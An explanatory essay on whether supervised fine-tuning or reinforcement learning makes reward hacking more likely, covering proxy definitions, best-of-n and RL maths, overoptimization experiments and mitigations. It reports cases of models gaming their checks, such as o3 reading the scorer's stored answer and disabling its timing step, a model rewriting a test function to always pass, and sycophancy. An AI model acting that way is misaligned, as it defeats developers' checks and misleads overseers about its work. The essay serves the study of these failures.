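# Does it matter for reward hacking whether a model is fine-tuned by supervised or reinforcement learning?

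## The two kinds of fine-tuning and why supervised training was thought safer

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Fine-tuning trains it further to answer questions, write code or follow instructions. Developers do this in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply target texts and adjust the model to make those texts more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

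The score in RL is nearly always a proxy for something harder to measure, and a model can learn to score well without doing what the proxy was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. Because RL is built around an explicit score, people have mostly blamed RL for the problem and considered SFT safer. Many methods regarded as supervised also use a score at some stage, so anyone judging a training pipeline needs to know how far this view holds.

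### What each method optimizes

A language model with parameters $\theta$ (its billions of adjustable numbers) gives a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It builds the response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. SFT minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

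Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a fixed dataset of prompts with target responses, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that dataset, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the target, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The logarithm of a probability is close to zero when the probability is close to one and falls without limit as the probability shrinks, so the loss is large when the model gives the target tokens low probability. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use the same loss, called the negative log-likelihood, in the original training on web text. The main changes are the data and a mask over the prompt, so that the model learns to write responses rather than imitate users' questions. No term in the formula grades the target, so a wrong answer or a piece of code that cheats is treated the same way as a good response.

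RL maximizes a different quantity:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The dataset now holds only prompts. The model itself generates the response $y$, and $r(x,y)$ is the score that response receives. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become, and it is measured in nats. If a model stops producing outputs that made up half of its total probability and keeps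 the rest in proportion, each remaining output doubles in probability and the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat, so a smaller $\beta$ leaves the optimizer freer to raise the score. Lambert describes much of the research on this kind of training as the study of how to use a "KL budget".

The two formulas differ most in where $y$ comes from. In SFT, $y$ is fixed before training, whereas in RL the current model generates it, so the data change as the model changes. RL also scores the response as a whole and can make unwanted responses less likely, while SFT only raises the probability of the responses it is given.

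### The usual order of stages

Developers usually use both methods. Lambert gives the standard sequence as SFT, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check such as a unit test supplies the score. The pattern goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on roughly 10,000 examples, most written by humans. It then collected comparisons between answers to 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Finally, it ran RL against the reward model on 31,000 prompts, a procedure now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Tülu 3, an open model released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, went through all three stages in their present form, with about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs,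 and a small RLVR run on about 10,000 prompts.

Later recipes mix the order of SFT and RL. DeepSeek first trained R1 with SFT on more than 100,000 heavily filtered reasoning samples from an earlier RL-trained model, then with a long run of RLVR. It then sampled from the resulting model, kept the better outputs, fine-tuned on a set of about 800,000 examples, and finished with more RL. By 2026 several developers were training a group of specialist models, each with its own SFT and extensive RL, and merging their skills into one final model. According to Lambert, DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten specialists. A given model has therefore usually gone through both SFT and RL more than once, and some of the SFT data came from models already trained with RL.

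### Proxies and how models hack them

A proxy is the score that training uses in place of what the developers want, which is called the true objective. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives the everyday examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. Experimenters measure the true objective with a check that training never uses, such as a second set of tests for code.

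Reward hacking, in its broad sense, is behaviour that scores well on the proxy but fails the true objective. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting it, includes a case where a model with access to its own test file replaces the checking function with one that always passes. In another, milder case, a scoring rule counts positive words in a recommendation letter, and the model uses superlatives instead of evidence. Specification gaming is an older term with nearly the same meaning, which Google DeepMind (2020) illustrated with a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers.

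Overoptimization is the stage at which further optimization still raises the proxy but lowers the true objective. For example, a summarizer's reward-model score may keep rising while readers like its summaries less. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when doing so makes the response less accurate or the advice less sound. A chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan is sycophantic, and if users rate praise highly, it is also hacking the ratings.

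Reward hacking has proved hard to define precisely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, and called a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Hardly any proxy meets that standard. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that it admits only proxies equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. They start instead from the reason people choose a proxy, which is that it tracks the true objective in the behaviour they have seen so far.

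Their definition has two parts. Take a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, "policy" being the RL word for a system's way of choosing what to do; in RLHF it is the SFT model. A function $\tilde R$ is a correlated proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a positive correlation $\rho$ over what the base policy does. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimized for $\tilde R$ ends up with less true reward than the base policy had:

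$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

where $J(\pi,R)$ is the average reward $R$ that policy $\pi$ collects. One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars try to smooth the flow. Average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. Optimized hard, it led the cars to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic sped along while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The same thing happened with a language model. With a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the "true" reward, the base model scored 16.37 on the larger one. RL without a penalty for moving away from the base model brought that down to 9.16, and RL with a well-chosen KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The larger reward model is of course a stand-in as well, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimization could hack it too.

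They also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations under the base policy, which put both rewards on a common scale. $\chi^2$ is a divergence related to KL that gives more weight to behaviour the base policy almost never showed. A gain on the proxy guarantees a true gain only if it exceeds a penalty, which grows as the proxy gets worse and as the model moves further from the base policy. The inequality has no term for the training algorithm, and a supervised method that selects outputs by score can also move a model away from its base policy.

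This definition is stricter than ordinary usage in one way. It does not count a coding model as reward hacking if the model games one test in ten but solves more problems overall than it did before. Experimenters who want to count individual cheats need a test for single outputs. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) has a convenient one, which counts an output as a hack if it earns the proxy reward while the loophole is open and fails once the loophole is closed.

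### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Whether the choice between SFT and RL matters also depends on what "reward hacking" means. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two phenomena that go by the name. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" happens in training, when the training process rewards a strategy that the developers would have preferred it not to reward, and the model learns that strategy. "Task gaming" is when a model cheats on a task it has been given, whatever the origin of that behaviour.

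Exploiting a faulty score in training and gaming tasks often occur together, since a coding environment with weak tests will reward cheating on tests. But each can occur without the other. A reward model that scores flattery too highly may produce a sycophantic chatbot that never cheats on a task. The essay also cites experiments in which models began to game tasks after training on documents about reward hacking, even though no faulty score had rewarded this behaviour.

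*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a well-known report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes task gaming by OpenAI's o3. METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's program searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure the running time. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such a plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. But METR's tests gave the model no reward, as a footnote in the report acknowledges. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat for reward in training. That is plausible, but the tests alone cannot establish it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* mentions the speculation that even perfectly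 sound RL might make a model generally persistent, which could then lead it to cheat.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reserves "reward hacking" for the exploitation of faulty rewards in RL training and uses "specification gaming" for what models do in deployment. But it classifies sycophancy as deployment behaviour, whereas the essay treats it as a product of training.

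If reward hacking means exploiting the score used in training, a model cannot do it under SFT on human-written texts, because that training has no score. The essay rightly finds it too broad to count the likelihood of the target text as an implicit reward, since any undesired behaviour from any training would then be hacking. Under this first definition, the risk depends on whether any part of the training pipeline uses a score, whatever that stage is called. If reward hacking instead means behaving as though there were a score to game, the choice of algorithm gives much less protection, since a model can learn that behaviour from examples.

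### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai (2019) made a clear early case for supervised training in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, which discusses oracles, hypothetical AI systems that only answer questions. One worry was that an oracle rewarded for accuracy might learn to make self-confirming predictions. For example, if everyone trusts an oracle and it predicts that a company's shares will fall by evening, people sell, and the shares fall. Wei Dai argued that supervised training removes this problem, and reward hacking along with it, provided that only an automatic system sees the oracle's output during training. That system should be secure because "it's just computing a simple distance metric" between the output and the correct label. He added that the oracle must not influence the label, so people writing it may look at the question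 but not at the oracle's answer.

The reasoning that supervised training is safer is sound but incomplete. Supervised training measures an output's distance from a fixed label, which is smallest only when the output matches the label. In reinforcement learning, a judge scores the outputs, and many different outputs may get full marks, including some that nobody wanted.

The replies disputed the word "secure". Alex Turner objected that a physical computer calculates the loss, in a world the oracle's predictions can affect, so the proposal amounts to relying on strong containment of a hostile system. Wei Dai answered that the risk still seemed much smaller than under RL. Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, does not push a model towards tampering with its grader. A model that tampered would have acquired an aim of its own, a problem researchers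 study separately as inner alignment. Wei Dai accepted the point but found it uncomfortable, because a model that tries to match the label and one that tries to make the grader output a low loss behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so observers can't tell them apart by watching those episodes.

Other commenters asked whether a model might accept a worse result in one episode to do better in later ones. Ofer, who had raised the possibility with a made-up learning rule, later agreed that his reasoning did not apply to gradient descent. Evan Hubinger thought such a model might still arise if far-sighted systems are easier to find through training. A more practical problem, raised in a reply under *Counterfactual Oracles*, is that if several groups each train an oracle on the same market, each oracle's labels reflect the others' predictions, so none of the labels is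 independent.

Wei Dai later added a note that he had changed his mind. He still thought that the loss in supervised training is usually simpler than an RL reward, and so harder to hack, and that the model cannot find a hack by trial and error because it does not explore. But he no longer thought it wise to rely on the loss being simpler for safety.

Most of this exchange concerns a capable system that attacks its own grader, but in ordinary pipelines the condition can fail without any attack. Suppose a developer samples sixteen solutions to each programming problem from a model, runs the unit tests, keeps the solutions that pass and fine-tunes the model on them. As in the case Wei Dai had in mind, the last step uses a fixed text and a simple measure of distance from it, but here the model wrote the text and a test selected it. If one of the sixteen passed because it had the expected answers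 written into it, that solution is now a label, and training raises its probability just as it does for the others. The proxy now acts through the choice of data rather than through the loss. Wei Dai had allowed for this in his answer to Turner, where he classed supervised learning with labels generated "after looking at the Oracle's output" as risky, along with RL.

Supervised training can also go wrong when the labels are independent of the model being trained. The model can't influence its own grade, but the labels can still be bad. For example, a model trained on the outputs of a different model that was trained with RL can learn that model's cheats.

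Who wrote the training data and what selected it therefore distinguish the common methods more than their names do. It also matters whether training makes bad outputs less likely or only leaves them out of the data, and whether the improved model writes the next batch. The comparison includes best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs but changes no parameters, and DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

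| Method | Who wrote the data | What selected it | Are bad examples pushed down? | Does the loop repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human demonstrations | People | The developers' own review | No | No |
| SFT on another model's outputs | Another model, often RL-trained | Often a filter, such as an answer check | No | Usually not |
| Best-of-n | The model itself, at the time of use | The highest score among n outputs | No; the parameters stay as they are | No |
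| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model itself | A test, reward model or other filter | No; the filter discards them | Once, or in rounds (expert iteration) |
| DPO and other preference losses | The model itself or other models, sometimes people | A person or a model judging which output is better | Yes | Usually not; some developers collect new pairs in rounds |
| RL with a reward model (RLHF) | The current version of the model | The reward model's score | Yes | Yes, throughout training |
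| RLVR | The current version of the model | An automatic check, such as a unit test | Yes | Yes, throughout training |

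## How picking the highest-scoring output favours the proxy

Best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n outputs, is the simplest way to use a score. It involves no training, so the model cannot learn to hack anything, but the responses users receive still drift towards whatever raises the score. A short calculation gives the size of this drift.

### What best-of-n does to the output distribution

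Rank every possible response to a prompt by its score, and let $u(y)$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than $y$. If ties never happen, a random response is equally likely to land anywhere in this ranking. The best of n responses lands at or below a given $u$ only when all n of them do, which has probability $u^n$. The derivative of that, $n u^{n-1}$, is the density of the winner's position, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of each response by this amount:

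$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; n\,u(y)^{n-1}$$

Picking the highest-scoring of n = 16 responses makes a response at the very top of the score distribution 16 times as likely as before, while a median-scoring one drops to about 1/2,000 of its former probability.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected outputs. That comes to $\log n$ plus $(n-1)$ times the average of $\log u$, and the average of $\log u$ for the winner is $-1/n$. The result is

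$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

It grows slowly. Going from n = 100 to n = 1,000 adds only about 2.3 nats.

Many papers treated this formula as exact. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that it is an upper bound, exact only in the idealized case where the same response never comes up twice. If no single response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For a long essay, $\delta$ is tiny and the formula is almost exact. For short answers, it can be far too high. In one of the paper's examples, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, because selection can do no more than return the better output every time, but the formula keeps rising with n.

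A pass/fail test behaves similarly. If a fraction $p$ of a model's solutions pass and the selector picks at random among those, the divergence can't exceed $\log(1/p)$, however many samples the model draws. The ratio of honest to cheating solutions among those that pass also stays the same. Even so, on a problem so hard that 1% of samples pass honestly and 4% pass by cheating, four in five of the passing solutions selected are cheats at any $n$.

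### A flaw in the top 1%

Suppose a reward model ranks responses well, except that it gives its highest scores to responses with one particular flaw, such as invented citations. Every response in the top 1% by score has the flaw, and no other response does. A flawed response has a true quality of zero, and any other response has a true quality equal to its position $u$ in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Best-of-n returns a flawed response unless all n draws fall outside the top 1%, so the chance of getting one is $1 - 0.99^n$. The average true quality of the returned response is $\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.99^{\,n+1}$.

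| n | Chance that the selected response is flawed | Average position in the score ranking | Average true quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.94 | 0.79 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.98 | 0.51 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.996 | 0.08 | 4.55 |

True quality peaks at about ten samples. With 64 samples it is barely better than with one, and with 256 almost every selected output is flawed. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady improvement.

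The divergence in the KL column depends only on n, so it measures how strongly the method selects but not what it selects for. It would be the same if the top 1% were the best responses the model ever wrote.

Best-of-n can multiply the probability of a hack by at most n. If the reference model produces a hack once in a million responses, the hack will appear at most 64 times in a million under best-of-64. A rare hack will become common only if n is very large or some other process first makes the hack more likely.

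### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

RL with a KL penalty also has an optimum that one can write down. Its objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model, is largest for

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective to get $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So ideal RL, like best-of-n, keeps the reference model's responses and changes their probabilities. If one response scores higher than another by $\beta$, its odds against the other grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

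Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) showed in *BOND* that best-of-n is itself the exact solution of a KL-regularized RL problem. The reward in that problem is $\log u$, the logarithm of a response's position in the ranking, and the penalty coefficient is $\beta = 1/(n-1)$, so n = 16 corresponds to a coefficient of 1/15. When there are no ties, this follows from rewriting $n u^{n-1}$ as $n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}$.

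Best-of-n and RL use the score differently. Best-of-n depends only on how responses rank. If a bug in the reward model gives one response a score of 1,000 when the runner-up has 3, that response wins, but it would also have won with 3.1. Under RL, a response's weight grows exponentially with its score, whereas best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that relying on rank makes best-of-n harder to hack. They also point out that the logarithm makes avoiding bad responses matter more than finding excellent ones, because moving from the 1st percentile to the 50th gains far more than moving from the 50th to the 99th.

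This is also why the same KL divergence can produce very different amounts of hacking. In the example above, best-of-64 reaches a flaw rate of 47% at 3.17 nats, but much of that divergence comes from shifting probability among the 99% of responses without the flaw. Ideal RL on a score with only two levels, high for flawed responses and low for all others, reaches the same 47% at 1.50 nats.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turned the comparison into a pair of theorems about behaviour. Let $g(x,y)$ measure anything of interest in a response, for instance 1 if it agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Theorem 1 concerns the RL optimum:

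$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\right)$$

and Theorem 3 concerns best-of-n:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = n\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; u^{n-1}\right)$$

The identity holds in both cases because each method multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a weight that averages one under that model. The new average of $g$ is the reference model's average of the product of $g$ and the weight. Subtracting the original average of $g$ leaves the covariance between $g$ and the weight. For best-of-n, the identity and the density $n u^{n-1}$ both require scores without ties. For the invented citations at n = 64, the identity gives an increase of 46 percentage points, from 1% to 47%, as in the table.

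A behaviour becomes more common when responses that show it tend to get more than their share of the weight. Both weights rise steeply towards the top of the ranking, so a few flattering responses with very high scores can outweigh many with low scores. A reward model that scores honest corrections higher on average can therefore still make a model more flattering once the optimization is strong enough. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change under RL is also proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the reference model already shows it, so selection has little flattery to amplify on a question where that model almost never flatters.

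According to these results, the problem comes from the score and from what the reference model already writes. Stronger optimization, whether through n or $\beta$, amplifies a bias the score already has. Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction for sycophancy with real reward models, and the sycophancy rate under best-of-n moved in the direction the scores implied.

The theorems describe RL less completely than best-of-n. Theorem 3 describes what best-of-n does, because selection happens separately for each prompt, but Theorem 1 describes an optimum that actual RL training only approaches. A real run stops after a limited number of steps. It also adjusts one set of parameters for all prompts, so rewarding agreement on questions of taste may make a model more agreeable on questions of fact, even where the score penalizes agreement. The covariance is also based on the reference model's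 distribution, whereas an RL run keeps sampling from a model that has already changed.

### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure how true quality changes with the amount of optimization against a proxy. This would have required too many labels from human raters, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT work, in place of the raters. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses and always preferred the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized GPT-3-type models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed. They used best-of-n and, for RL, proximal policy optimization (PPO),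 a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. Most of the RL runs had no KL penalty.

With either method the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

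The $\alpha$s and $\beta$s are coefficients fitted separately for each method, and these $\beta$s are unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how much real improvement optimizing the proxy brings at first, and $\beta$ how quickly that improvement fades. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For RL, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance.

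The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of divergence, and it still held when they later ran n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$s, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one's.

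RL used far more KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n to achieve the same effect, good or bad. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its divergence grows with $\log n$. Each RL step starts from where the last one ended, so without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is unsuitable for comparing how much optimization different methods have applied. RL looks slower to overoptimize when plotted against KL, but the methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. RL needed a somewhat larger rise in the proxy at first to match best-of-n's gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n did. In this setting, RL was no worse than best-of-n as a way to use a flawed reward model.

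The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, which had about the same effect as stopping training early, but it did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. This result may depend heavily on the training settings. It fits with Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that RL with a penalty ended far better than RL without one, since stopping in time helps a great deal when training would otherwise continue past the peak in gold score.

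Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Random noise in the proxy could make the gold score level off, but it need not make it fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing a higher proxy score then never lowers the true reward on average, though the proxy overstates the gain. If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is noise. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

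Collecting new labels during training should reduce that second kind of error, though not ordinary noise. Under simplifying assumptions, their RL curve implies that splitting the same total distance into $k$ stages, and training a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. They did not test this, and the formula must fail for large enough $k$.

The gold model in this experiment labels with perfect consistency and has the same architecture as the proxies, so the curves don't capture how human raters disagree with one another and sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. Label noise alone can make the peak come much earlier. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong,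 about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16, which is under 2 nats.

### When the decline has to come

The 2022 curves were fitted to data. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) asked when a decline is mathematically unavoidable. They describe the proxy's faults by the true reward, $r_{\text{true}}(u)$, at each position $u$ in the proxy's ranking. The expected true reward under best-of-n is then the average of $r_{\text{true}}(u)$ weighted by the density $n u^{n-1}$, which shifts towards the top of the ranking as n increases. If $r_{\text{true}}$ has at most one peak or one dip along the ranking, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n increases.

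That leaves four possible curves, and which one applies depends on whether the true reward rises or falls with the score at each end of the ranking. If it rises at both ends, more selection keeps helping. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the expected true reward climbs, peaks and then declines, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, more selection first lowers the expected true reward and then raises it, which they call "reward grokking". If it falls at both ends, any selection lowers the expected true reward.

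The theorem is stated too broadly, for any bounded true reward. As n grows, best-of-n draws from thinner and thinner slices at the top of the ranking, and if quality goes up, down and up again across those slices, the curve can do the same. Also, n can't be less than one, so when quality peaks low in the ranking, the predicted rise would happen below that minimum and a developer sees only the decline.

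The invented-citations example follows the second curve, peaking at ten samples. At large n, the outcome depends entirely on the highest-scoring responses. An ordinary accuracy test of a reward model includes very few of these, so a reward model can be right on 99% of typical responses and its curve can still end in collapse.

In a more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxy reward models of 44 million parameters on preferences from AlpacaRM, an established reward model trained on human judgements, which served as the true reward. The proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. The researchers then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward clearly peaked and then declined as selection grew stronger. In others, the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout,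 so it was best not to select at all.

"Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models" introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, generates one more than that many outputs, and returns the highest-scoring one. When scores are uniformly distributed, its output distribution is within 0.007 nats of divergence of the RL optimum with the same average score. In that case, sampling and scoring without changing any weights can closely approximate the distribution that ideal RL would produce, including its overoptimization.

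### Holding the selection back

A developer can stop increasing n where the true reward peaks, but has to find that point first. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds it from a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. This set only has to be collected once, so the true scores can come from a stronger judge that would cost too much to run on everything. HedgeTune can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which chooses among the n responses at random with a preference for high scores. In one test, the researchers made the proxy wrong on only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about n = 50 on, the tuned soft version achieved a true reward about 10% higher than plain best-of-n.

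Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, looked for a method that doesn't need to stop. They first bounded how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $C$ is large if the reference model rarely writes the responses that the comparison policy favours, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary responses. More samples shrink the first term because good responses turn up more often. The second term grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely, and the responses it favours may be those the reward model scores wrongly. A typical error of 0.05 can cause a loss of 0.2 at n = 16 and 0.4 at n = 64. These are worst-case figures, but Huang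 and colleagues prove that the loss does grow at this rate for some reward models.

Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with one based on $\chi^2$, the divergence that also appears in Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound. The optimum then multiplies each response's probability by a weight that is zero below some threshold score and rises linearly above it. This gives much less weight to extreme scores than RL's exponential does. To sample from the optimum, the method draws n responses to estimate the threshold, then draws new ones and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. For a fixed penalty strength, the true reward has a guaranteed minimum however large n becomes. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell with more samples, while the new method did not show the later drop.

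In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that the $\chi^2$ method seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n, because it holds back all unusual responses alike, including unusually good ones. They penalise individual responses instead. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on the language model's typical outputs. A large prediction error means the response is probably unlike those outputs, so the method subtracts the error from the response's score. Training the network requires prompts and the language model's responses, but no labels.

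They tried this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to n = 512 samples per problem. The network was trained only on GSM8K problems, so they tested how well it transferred to MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
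|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak and removed most of the decline. On the other two sets, the best method was to ignore the reward model and choose the most typical response. On BigBench-Hard, selection by the reward model alone ended at 1.7% accuracy, so the responses it scored highest were almost always wrong.

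In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long step-by-step answer first among 1,000 responses, although it was wrong and wasn't in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Part of the penalty's success may therefore come from detecting the expected format, which happens to go with correctness on these benchmarks. The penalty may help less when a hack looks ordinary.

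Ichihara and colleagues studied related methods that subtract a penalty from the score for differing from the reference model. One version prefers responses that are similar in meaning to the other n − 1 samples. They show that maximizing a score minus a KL penalty is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case score over a set of possible errors, so the penalty protects against a faulty reward model. This guarantee covers only errors within that set, and it requires choosing responses at random from the resulting distribution. In their experiments, a much cruder rule that regularizes by sentence length did as well as the elaborate penalties or better.

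All these methods can delay or reduce overoptimization, but none of them makes the proxy more accurate. Choosing how strongly to apply them also requires outside information, either a sample of true scores or a benchmark with known answers.

### Copying the selection into the weights

Drawing 64 responses for every question is expensive, so developers often pay the cost once, by fine-tuning a model on the winners. Meta did this with Llama 2. The procedure is plain SFT, and Sessa and colleagues made explicit what its loss does here. Minimizing the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi)$ from the best-of-n distribution to the model being trained has the gradient

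$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_n}\!\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

and this is the gradient of SFT on best-of-n outputs. A model that fits the data perfectly will produce with a single sample what the old model produced with n. In the example with n = 64, it would invent citations 47% of the time, with no reward model anywhere in sight.

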